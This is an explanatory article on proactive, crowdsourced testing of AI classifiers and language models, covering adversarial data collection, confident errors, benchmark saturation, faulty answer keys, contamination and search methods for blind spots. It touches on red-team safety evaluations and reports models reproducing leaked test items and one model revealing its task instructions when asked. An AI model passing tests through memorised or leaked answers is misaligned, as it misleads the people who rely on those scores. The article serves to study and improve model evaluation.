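# Proactive testing of AI systems with crowdsourced errors

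## What is proactive testing of an AI system?

In proactive testing, people write new inputs during the test to try to make an AI model fail, and the model's developers then study the failures. The usual alternative is to run the model on inputs chosen in advance and count how many it gets right. *Challenge AI's Mind* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and presented Challenge.AI, a system that pays people online to write inputs and check what others have written. The system was used to test a sentiment classifier, which is simple enough to illustrate nearly all of the method.

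### Classifiers, confidence and test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a piece of text, such as a review or a post, as positive, negative or neutral. Engineers usually collect example texts and have people label each one correctly, rather than writing the rules by hand. A learning algorithm then uses these examples, called the training data, to find which words go with which label.

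Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a small example in which a classifier is trained on five snippets of film reviews, three negative and two positive. The classifier has to label the phrase "predictable with no fun". For each class, it starts with the class's share of the training data (3/5 for negative, 2/5 for positive) and multiplies by a figure for each word that reflects how often the word appeared in that class. "Predictable" and "no" appeared only in negative snippets, and "fun" only in a positive one. The classifier ignores "with", which appeared in none. The results are about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the label is negative. Rescaling the two figures to add up to one gives negative a probability of about 65%.

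That probability, which the model assigns to its own answer, is called its confidence. Modern classifiers do far more elaborate calculations, but they too usually produce a probability for each label. The calculations don't guarantee that a model will be right 65% of the time when its confidence is 65%.

To find out how good a classifier is, developers hold back some labelled texts from training and run the finished model on them. Accuracy is the share of these held-out texts on which the model's label matches the human one. A held-out collection that developers reuse unchanged is called a fixed test set, or static benchmark. Fu and colleagues ran their target model (the model under test) on a fixed test set of 12,284 sentences from Twitter. Because accuracy is a single number for the whole collection, it can hide failures on rare cases. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets,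 of which 100 are about a company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pies" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100.

### What Fu and colleagues added

Their definition differs from this routine in two ways. Testers collect new data from outside the existing set during the test, and developers can ask for more inputs of a particular kind.

Fu and colleagues interviewed five developers, and one of them, D3, explained why developers should test a model on data from outside the test set. D3 evaluated models on an open dataset for research, but thought this would not be enough before putting a model to real use. D3 said that ordinary testing assumes the test data resemble the training data. This assumption may not hold for sentences written by strangers.

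Some developers already tested models by hand with particular kinds of input. D2's team had once given a model Asian and Western names, and male and female names, to see whether its predictions changed. Proactive testing lets developers who suspect a weakness ask a crowd for inputs that might expose it. D3 wanted sentences that combine positive and negative words, such as "I am happy, but...", and "mixed sentiment" became one of the two kinds of sentence for which Challenge.AI paid extra.

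Crowd workers, who sign up on an online platform and earn a small fee per task, fill these orders. Programs could already produce inputs that made classifiers fail, mostly by swapping or deleting words and characters in existing sentences. Fu and colleagues objected that these inputs were often unnatural or lost their meaning, and a developer learns little from a wrong label on a garbled sentence.

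Much of the later literature uses a related term, adversarial data collection, for asking people to write inputs that a particular model gets wrong and other people get right. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) sets its contributors this task. Most proactive testing works this way, but a developer could also order two hundred sarcastic sentences without asking anyone to fool the model, then look at all of them, including the ones the model handles well. Once somebody publishes an adversarial collection and others reuse it unchanged, it is a fixed test set.

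### One sentence, from worker to developer

To show how their system works, Fu and colleagues imagine a worker called Jane who writes a sarcastic complaint: "30 minutes to get a cup of tea, very good job".

Jane types the tea sentence into a web page and presses a button. The target model runs immediately, and the screen shows its label, positive, and its confidence. Researchers call this a model in the loop, meaning a live model whose answers the writer sees while composing. Challenge.AI also highlights the words that contributed most to the label, here "very good". Jane reports that she has won and gives the label she thinks is correct, negative. Then she replaces "good" with "excellent" and "impressive", and the model keeps failing.

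Jane earns a bonus for each failure she finds, so other workers have to check her claim. They provide at least five judgments of the sentence's sentiment, and the majority view counts as the truth. If the majority says negative, the tea sentence is a validated error. This check matters more for sentiment than for arithmetic, because people can disagree about sentiment. Another developer, D5, pointed out that three people may give three different answers for some sentences, and didn't think a wrong label on one of those was a severe mistake.

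Workers also put the sentence into a category. Fu and colleagues don't assign the tea sentence to one, but it seems to fit best under "subtle sentiment cues", the other category they paid extra for.

A developer then reads the sentence alongside other errors and looks for a pattern. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, one input that the target model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism or cause. A failure mode depends more on how the model fails than on the topic of the input. A sarcastic complaint about a late train would belong to the same failure mode as the tea sentence, but a plain complaint about cold tea that the model mislabelled because of a spelling mistake would not.

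This is also why Jane's rewordings are worth less than they look. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that another near-copy of a known error should earn less credit than an error from a different blind spot. Huang and colleagues suggest a simple score with the same effect:

U = Σₖ min(nₖ, m)

Here nₖ is the number of failures found in mode k, and m is the most that any one mode can add to the total. With m = 3, Jane's sarcastic tea complaints can add at most 3, so once she reaches that limit, she has to find a different weakness in the model to raise the total.

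A developer who suspects that sarcasm is causing the errors can test this by adding a "sarcasm" category and requesting more sarcastic sentences.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

Papers on this subject often promise to find "unknown" errors, and they don't all mean the same thing.

In machine learning, the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" usually refer to the model's confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, define a known unknown as an error that the model makes with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one that it makes with high confidence. Their example is an image classifier whose training data contain black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the model may learn to use colour alone. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.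 Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, explain that such errors are missed because a common practice is to ask a person only about the images on which the model is uncertain, so nobody would check the white dog.

"High" confidence needs a cut-off, and *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that some errors are to be expected above any cut-off. If a model's confidence figures are accurate, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong. A few confident errors are therefore not evidence of a fault unless there are more of them than the confidence figures imply.

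Elsewhere, "unknown" means unknown to people. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which deals with doubts about whether safety-critical systems are safe, uses "unknown unknowns" for risks that nobody has yet identified or anticipated. Fu and colleagues use "unknown" in a similar sense when they report that Challenge.AI helped developers discover unknown errors. It is clearer to call these errors "unknown to the developers" and to keep "unknown unknown" for confident mistakes.

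Either can occur without the other. D3 asked for mixed-sentiment sentences before the crowd had written any. Suppose the model labels "The room was dreadful, but I'd go back tomorrow" as negative with 98% confidence, and the validators say positive. This is an unknown unknown, even though D3 had anticipated this kind of error. D4 noticed while browsing the collected errors that the word "he" seemed to count towards a negative label and "she" towards a neutral one, a pattern the developers had not named in their first interviews. Suppose the model labeled one of the "he" sentences negative with only 40% confidence, just ahead of the other two labels. By confidence this is a known unknown, but it belongs to a pattern that was unknown to the developers.

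The two meanings were mixed up from early on. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost took the phrase "unknown unknowns" from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and applied it to a model's confident mistakes. They conclude that these mistakes "become" known unknowns once workers find them. That is true for the people who run the model, but the model keeps giving the same wrong answer with the same confidence until somebody changes it.

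### Finding, estimating and repairing

If the validators agree with Jane, the tea sentence shows that the model can fail on sarcasm, but not how often it does. D2 ran into this problem after filtering the collected errors for the word "Trump" and finding two sentences. D2 couldn't tell whether the model was biased about the name, because the interface showed only errors. Two errors would mean a 100% failure rate if the model had been given only two sentences with "Trump" in them, but 1% if it had been given two hundred.

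Estimating how common a failure is requires a random sample of the inputs that the model receives in use, counting correct answers as well as wrong ones. Fu and colleagues recommend that later systems show developers the sentences that did not fool the model. This would supply a denominator, but the resulting rate would still not be the error rate in everyday use, because people wrote those sentences to trick the model and ordinary users are unlikely to write that way. Fu and colleagues also describe proactive testing as giving a "comprehensive evaluation" of a model's performance, which seems to me too strong for a method that deliberately looks for errors.

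Fixing a model is a separate problem from finding its errors. The errors can be added to the training data with their correct labels, but Attenberg and colleagues call the question of whether this helps "very complicated". Loading the training data with a model's biggest mistakes can ruin the model, much as a few extreme points can drag a fitted line away from all the others. But boosting, which gives extra weight to the cases the current model gets wrong, has been very successful. Bansal and Weld think that someone who only wants a more accurate classifier is probably better off labelling the inputs it is uncertain about. They value confident errors mainly for understanding a model's limits.

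A repair might not use the found sentences. D5 saw that errors on questions tended to be severe and proposed giving the model an extra feature that detects whether a sentence is a question. D4 wanted to check whether words like "he" and "she" were spread evenly across the labels in the training data.

### From web pages to language models

People tested AI systems this way before it was called proactive testing. In 2011 *Beat the Machine* offered crowd workers money for web pages that a classifier got wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident. Challenge.AI followed in 2018, with custom-made categories. In September 2020 Facebook launched Dynabench, a public platform on which people try to fool current models over repeated rounds. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) compares this to an oral exam, in which a student who has only memorised facts will struggle with unexpected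 questions.

Language models now do much of the work of writing test questions. In ProbeLLM, a language model that can search the web and run code writes the questions and works out the reference answers, and a search procedure chooses where to probe next based on the target model's failures so far. Huang and colleagues ran it against twelve target models. Language models can also do the validators' job. A language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct is called a judge model. Automation brings back the problem that Jane's validators were there to solve, because an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can make a good answer look like a failure, as Huang and colleagues warn.

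## Why can a fixed test set miss important errors?

A fixed test set can reveal errors only on the inputs it contains, and only where its answer key is right. The same people usually collect the test and training data in the same way, so the inputs missing from the test set are often the ones the model handles worst.

### Test data from the same source as the training data

The examples that developers hold back for testing often come from the same collection as the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two share the same biases, so the score can overestimate how well the model will do in real use. Take the classifier that learned to tell dogs from cats by colour. If its developers hold back a fifth of the same photographs for testing, these will also show only black dogs and white or brown cats, and the colour rule will get them all right.

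Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList, a tool for writing tests that a fixed test set leaves out. The user picks an ability, such as handling negation, and fills a sentence template with words from lists, which produces many short cases with known answers. They tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment test set. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 98% of these sentences.

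People rarely write sentences like that, so the original scores may have been about right for ordinary reviews. But the scores didn't show that putting a few words between "wouldn't say" and "great" could reverse the answer.

### Rare but serious cases

A test set drawn at random from real use avoids this problem but runs into another. Attenberg and colleagues describe a firm whose classifier flags web pages containing hate speech, so that advertisers can keep their ads off them. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain any. Suppose that the share is exactly 0.1%, that the classifier is wrong on 5% of the pages in each class, and that somebody checks 20,000 random pages:

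| | Pages | Errors at 5% | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | 20 | 1 | hate speech passed as harmless |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 999 | false alarm |

The checker reads 20,000 pages to find one example of the error that the firm most wants to avoid, a hateful page that the classifier missed. (Attenberg and colleagues print "95% error rate" here, evidently a slip for 95% accuracy, since a classifier with a 95% error rate would miss 19 of the 20 hateful pages.) As with the tweets about pies, overall accuracy doesn't help, because it would fall only from 95.0% to 94.9% if the classifier missed all 20 hateful pages.

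Even if a firm missed only one page in 20,000, it would miss 50,000 when filtering a billion. It might not find out about them, because nobody may ever report a hateful page that the classifier passed, whereas a bank eventually hears about a fraud from the customer. Particular kinds of hate speech are rarer still, such as the hatred of dwarves and of data miners that Attenberg and colleagues came across.

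Now suppose that the checker finds no missed pages at all. A simple rule from medical statistics tells us how much comfort to take from this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well when n is above 30. After 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 1%.

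When estimating how much hate speech the classifier misses, n counts only the hateful pages. There are 20 of these among the 20,000 web pages, which is too few for the shortcut. By the full formula, even if the classifier catches all 20, it could still be missing about 14% of hateful pages overall.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still give one to up to about 0.57% of such prompts, or 1 in 175. Kaur still treats clean results as evidence, but their strength depends on which harm rates are being compared. A clean run of 520 is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The calculation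 assumes that the trials are roughly independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten trials, and it covers only the kind of prompt in the set.

### Why not check the answers the model is unsure about?

Random checking wastes so much effort that developers usually check the answers in which the model has low confidence, which does find more errors. Suppose a model gives 9,000 answers with 99% confidence and 1,000 with 60% confidence, and that these confidence levels are accurate. Checking 100 of the low-confidence answers will find about 40 errors, compared with about one in 100 of the high-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers contain about 90 errors in total, and someone who checks only low-confidence answers will never see them.

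Attenberg and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a compromise, in which the checker divides the answers into equal bands of confidence and samples the same number from each. Because most of a good model's answers fall in the top band, this heavily oversamples the unsure ones. Dropping the confident bands would find the most errors for the money, but they would all be known unknowns, meaning errors in answers the model was already unsure about. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that finding one mistake among a capable model's confident answers may take millions of samples, so they paid people to hunt for such mistakes instead.

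### Accidental cues

A model can also get the right answer for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Kiela and colleagues argue that accidental patterns make many test sets artificially easy. One of their examples is natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Sometimes the second sentence alone gives away the answer. If the people who wrote the contradictions often used the word "nobody", a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" and score well without comparing the sentences.

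Multiple-choice tests also help models, in a different way, by showing them the possible answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen language models questions from medical exams, first with the answer choices and then without them. A judge model decided whether each free-text answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine had the largest drops.

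Guessing explains part of this gap. A model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without the choices, and guessed among four choices on the rest, would score about 63%. Some of the remaining 19 or so points may be harmless, because an exam question can be too vague to answer without its choices. But the choices may also help a model pick out a plausible answer or rule out weak ones, and real patients don't come with a list of four possible diagnoses.

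### Saturation

A test set is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that it can no longer distinguish them. The classic case is GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks released in 2018 with a single average score. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019. It estimates human performance at 87.1, based on people who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best model had reached 88.4 by early July, and introduces a harder replacement of the same name. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows a Microsoft model already ahead of the human baseline on that test too, by 90.3 to 89.8.

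These models had not mastered English. GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set of sentences that experts wrote to test particular constructions. Wang and colleagues report that models scored 0.42 on it and people 0.80, where 1 is perfect. On some constructions the models did no better than chance.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation has become. For each of 60 benchmarks for language models, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

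S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, or roughly how far apart the two scores might be by chance. S approaches 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE. A benchmark counted as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 is less trustworthy than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how SE is calculated. To stop very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated SE as if a set of n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 93%. Their formula gives S ≈ 0.70, so the set just qualifies as highly saturated, although a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is far too big to be luck. When they reran the analysis with the real sizes, the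 ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

They also found that private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 test sets were private.

If a test covers a skill properly and every leading model scores near the maximum, the models have probably learned the skill. Saturation becomes a problem when developers assume this and stop looking at the remaining errors.

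### Wrong answer keys

When a model scores about 95% on a test set, developers tend to blame the other 5% on mistakes in the test and move on to a harder one. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was justified for fifteen well-known test sets. They gave the questions to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong.

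Many of the questions were bad. One maths problem starts with ten stalls of cows and later has twenty. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had faults, and in most of the fifteen sets more than half of the apparent model failures came from the test. But cleaning the sets also revealed real failures that noise in the old answer keys had hidden. On most of the tasks, no model got everything right. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one over 85% of the time. These were the models of January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

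They acknowledge that their method misses a wrong answer in the key when every model gives that same answer. Nobody reads the question in that case, so the test counts the shared mistake as a success.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that labels are rarely revisited after release and that later benchmarks copy wrong answers along with the questions. Of the questions that Land's automatic detector flagged, 81% turned out to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of academic questions, contain errors. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on an Arabic counterpart to about 96%.

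In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real software problems, and each fix is checked with hidden tests rather than an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them were flawed, or about 16% of the full set. For example, one hidden test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail.

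OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation.

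Tests that check too little can miss errors because an incomplete fix can pass them. This makes them a bigger concern when looking for missed errors than tests that are too strict, which make a model look worse than it is. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro chose tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of its tasks.

### Contamination

A model's training data is contaminated when it includes test questions or close versions of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Text gathered from the web may include the test files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The question-and-answer sets used for later training may contain similar questions. Some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their models' scores. Filters that search for exact matches don't catch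 paraphrases.

The plainest evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of four base models, which are language models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. The study gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling "examble".

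The amount of leakage varied widely between models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. When the study marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

That correction is deliberately strict, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, which surely understates its programming ability. The correction can also overstate a model's ability, because it doesn't adjust for questions that the model had seen but didn't reproduce in full.

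*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure during training changes a model's test score in a controlled experiment. Singh wrote new four-option programming tasks in which the right option depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. One version of a model trained on the facts for half of the tasks and another version trained on the facts for the other half, so Singh could compare the two on the same task. On tasks whose facts they had not seen, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Training on the facts added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

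After Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost the same, between 3.2 and 10.3 points, so rewording a leaked test does not make it clean. These effects may differ in size on real tests, because Singh repeated each fact many times in training and the models had no other way to find the answer.

Contamination does not always explain a high score. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, yet their accuracy held up on the rest. This suggests that they were not relying mainly on memory, although a model may have seen a question it cannot reproduce.

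When a model relies on memory, the test can miss a weakness that users will run into. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the task never gives the ranges. When the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. The researchers also reran 89 programming tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but users' own tasks will also differ a little from the published ones.

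### What fixed test sets do well

Fixed test sets are useful for things that a crowd hunting for errors can't easily do. If one crowd finds 200 errors in model A and another finds 300 in model B, the second crowd may just have been better at finding them. Giving both models the same questions removes this doubt. Other people can also repeat the test and either confirm the result or find out why theirs differs. The audits of answer keys were possible only because the questions had stayed the same.

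A fixed test set is also the natural way to catch regressions, which are things that used to work and have stopped working. SWE-bench borrows this idea from ordinary software engineering. Each problem has tests for the bug itself and tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. Developers can likewise rerun the same inputs on a model after every round of training. If a sentiment classifier labelled a sentence correctly last week and gets it wrong today, the latest change is the likely cause, but developers would miss this regression if they tested only new sentences each week.

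A fixed set can also measure an error rate if it is a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use. If the model gets 50 out of 1,000 such inputs wrong, the rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 points. Kaur lists this match between test and use among the basic requirements for any safety test. Many well-known benchmarks don't meet it. Medical exam questions, for instance, are not a random sample of what doctors ask.

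### Benchmarks that are regularly refreshed

Some benchmarks replace or add questions on a schedule. Singh describes LiveBench, which uses recent questions and updates often, and LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new programming problems. New questions address contamination directly, because a model can't have memorised a question that did not exist when its training ended. Harder questions can also undo saturation.

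Refreshing a test set with new questions protects it from contamination only temporarily. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories, forums and other datasets, which then end up in the next round of training data. Refreshing also makes scores harder to compare, which loses some of the usefulness of a fixed set. A model that scores 75% on June's questions is not necessarily better than one that scored 70% on March's, so a fair comparison requires running both on the same questions. New questions are also no more likely to have correct answers. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, was itself a replacement for a flawed test.

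Updating a test set also doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A system that passes all 300 questions in a fresh batch could still have a failure rate of 1%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates, along with adversarial data collection, larger or harder test sets, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Updates alone add few inputs of the kinds that the source rarely contains. A new batch of film reviews every month would still include very few sentences built like the one about the pilot and the Tuesday, unless somebody set out to write them.

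## Can people find mistakes a model is confident about?

People can find mistakes that a model is confident about. In the 2011 project *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg and colleagues paid untrained workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. The classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors they found. Later researchers wrote programs that choose which of a model's confident answers a person should check, and then combined these programs with a crowd. Nearly all of this work used models that are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but developers can still use the methods.

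### Four versions of Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues ran the game against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted web page addresses. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges read the pages and decided on the correct labels.

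In the first version, workers had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges before learning whether a page had beaten the machine, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

The second version ran the classifier immediately and asked the worker whether its verdict was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once a judge confirmed the error. This solved the delay but caused two new problems. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had called hateful. The firm cared most about hateful pages that the classifier had called harmless, but those were much harder to find. Workers also cheated a good deal, submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong about them.

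The third version split the game into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. Workers found this easier to understand, and it made some of the cheating pointless. If workers are looking for hate speech that the classifier misses, the system can immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly labels as hate speech.

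The fourth version changed the pay to depend on the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error it made with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for an error it made with lower confidence. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful. The sliding scale makes sense because the firm can find low-confidence errors without a crowd.

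It isn't clear how much the sliding scale helped, because Attenberg and colleagues changed the game one step at a time but don't report a trial comparing the scaled bonus with a flat one.

### Did the crowd do better than sampling?

The researchers compared the final version with the standard procedure, in which a checker samples the same number of pages from each confidence band.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
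| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

For hate speech, finding one error required reading about eleven sampled pages, but only about four pages submitted by workers.

These percentages leave out the work of searching, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. A worker who tried thirty pages and submitted one added only one page to the total. The 27% is therefore not the classifier's error rate, and it doesn't show that the crowd needed less labour overall. A fairer comparison would count errors per hour or per dollar, including workers' and judges' time, but the 2011 paper doesn't give these figures. The sampling procedure could also have found more errors by concentrating on low-confidence pages.

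Sampling and the crowd found different kinds of error, which is better evidence. Most of the errors from sampling were pages the classifier had labeled with low confidence. But 25% of the crowd's errors, or about one in every fifteen submissions, were offensive pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

### Were the errors patterns or oddities?

A confident error could be an isolated case that developers can learn nothing from. To test this, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model only on the errors the crowd had found. The new model had to separate the offensive pages the old classifier had passed from the harmless pages it had flagged. They used cross-validation, training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held back. If the errors had nothing in common, the new model should do badly on the held-back pages.

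A model trained and tested on the pages the crowd found did fairly well, while one trained and tested in the same way on the pages from sampling did worse. Neither worked well on the other's pages. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the crowd had found whole areas that the classifier systematically got wrong and that sampling had not explored.

However, a new model could do well on this test by learning to reverse the old classifier, even if the errors were scattered all over the web, because with only two classes the right answer to every error is the opposite of the old classifier's answer. The poor transfer between the two sets is some evidence against this explanation, since a perfectly reversed classifier would also get the sampled errors right. But many of those errors were close calls, where a slightly inaccurate reversal would often fail.

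The pages may also have been alike because of how workers searched. If one worker found a hateful forum and submitted ten pages from it, some would probably end up in the training set and others in the test set. The model would then look good on the test just by learning to recognise that forum. Reading the errors and naming what they have in common would be a more direct check.

### Letting a program choose what to check

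In Beat the Machine, people did all the searching. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave that job to a program and asked people only to label the inputs that it picked. The program needs a large collection of unlabelled inputs, together with the model's answer and confidence for each one. It doesn't need to know how the model works or what was in its training data. It works as follows:

1. Choose the class for which a wrong answer would be costly, and keep only the inputs that the model put in this class with more than 65% confidence.
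2. Sort these inputs into groups, so that the inputs in each group have similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as a list of the words or image patches that its members share.
3. Ask a person to label one input from each group.
4. Use the results to choose a group for the next check, and continue until the budget runs out.

The fourth step is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler wants to play the machine that pays best, but has to spend some money on the others to find out which one that is. A common solution is to give each group a score and choose the highest:

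score = average payoff + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of checks so far, and n is the number in this group. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so the program doesn't stop checking a group too early.

Suppose a model labels pictures as cats or dogs, and the program is checking those labelled "cat". It has checked ten white chihuahuas and found six errors, ten white cats and found none, and two brown dogs and found one. If each error is worth 1, the scores are about 1.39 for the chihuahuas, 0.79 for the white cats and 2.26 for the brown dogs. The program therefore picks its next picture from the brown dogs, even though the chihuahuas have had a higher error rate so far.

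Lakkaraju and colleagues made two changes to this scheme. They subtracted from each payoff a labelling cost, which for texts depended on length. They also gave less weight to old results from a group as the program used up the group, because a group that had many errors at the start may have few left. If a group had 50 pictures when a result came in and has 25 now, that result counts half as much as a new one.

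They tried the method on a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The program soon checked fewer white cats, which the classifier had been trained on. It often checked white chihuahuas until there were none left, and it kept checking brown dogs. On these pictures, it did better than checking at random or checking the least confident answers. It also did better than two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data, although they had access to that data and the program didn't.

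The method assumes that confident errors come in clumps and that the available features can tell the clumps apart. Otherwise, finding one error doesn't help locate the next, and the program does no better than blind search. In most of their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the clumps by removing particular kinds of example from the training data. The exception was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested on book reviews, which is closer to what happens when a firm uses an old model for a new purpose.

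Like a fixed test set, the program can also reveal errors only on inputs that are already in the collection.

### Rewarding new kinds of error

The bandit search gets the same reward for every error, so once it finds a group with many errors it tends to stay there. For example, Bansal and Weld trained a classifier on data with no black cats, and it sometimes mistook cats for dogs. Most of the first five errors that a bandit search found were tabby cats near a cage. The search also gets no reward for finding out how far a blind spot extends, and an extremely rare error counts as much as one in a region with many inputs.

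Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of errors for how much of the collection it "covers":

U = Σₓ cₓ · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every input x in the collection. The model's confidence in its answer on x is cₓ, and sim(x, q) measures how similar x is to a found error q. For each x, only the most similar error counts. Suppose there are two blind spots with ten pictures around each, and the model's confidence is 0.9 on all of them. An error in either blind spot has a similarity of 0.8 to the ten pictures around it and 0 to the other ten. The first error adds 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 to the sum. A second error in the same blind spot adds nothing for those pictures, but an error in the other blind spot adds 7.2.

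Their program is greedy, which means that at each step it checks the input with the highest expected gain. This gain is the extra coverage that an error there would bring, multiplied by the estimated chance that the model is wrong. After each check, the program updates this chance for a whole group of similar inputs. On four datasets, it achieved between 24% and 46% more of this reward than the bandit search, which is unsurprising because Lakkaraju and colleagues had designed the bandit search to maximise something else. On average, the program achieved 60.9% of the reward that a greedy search would get if it were given the locations of all the errors in advance.

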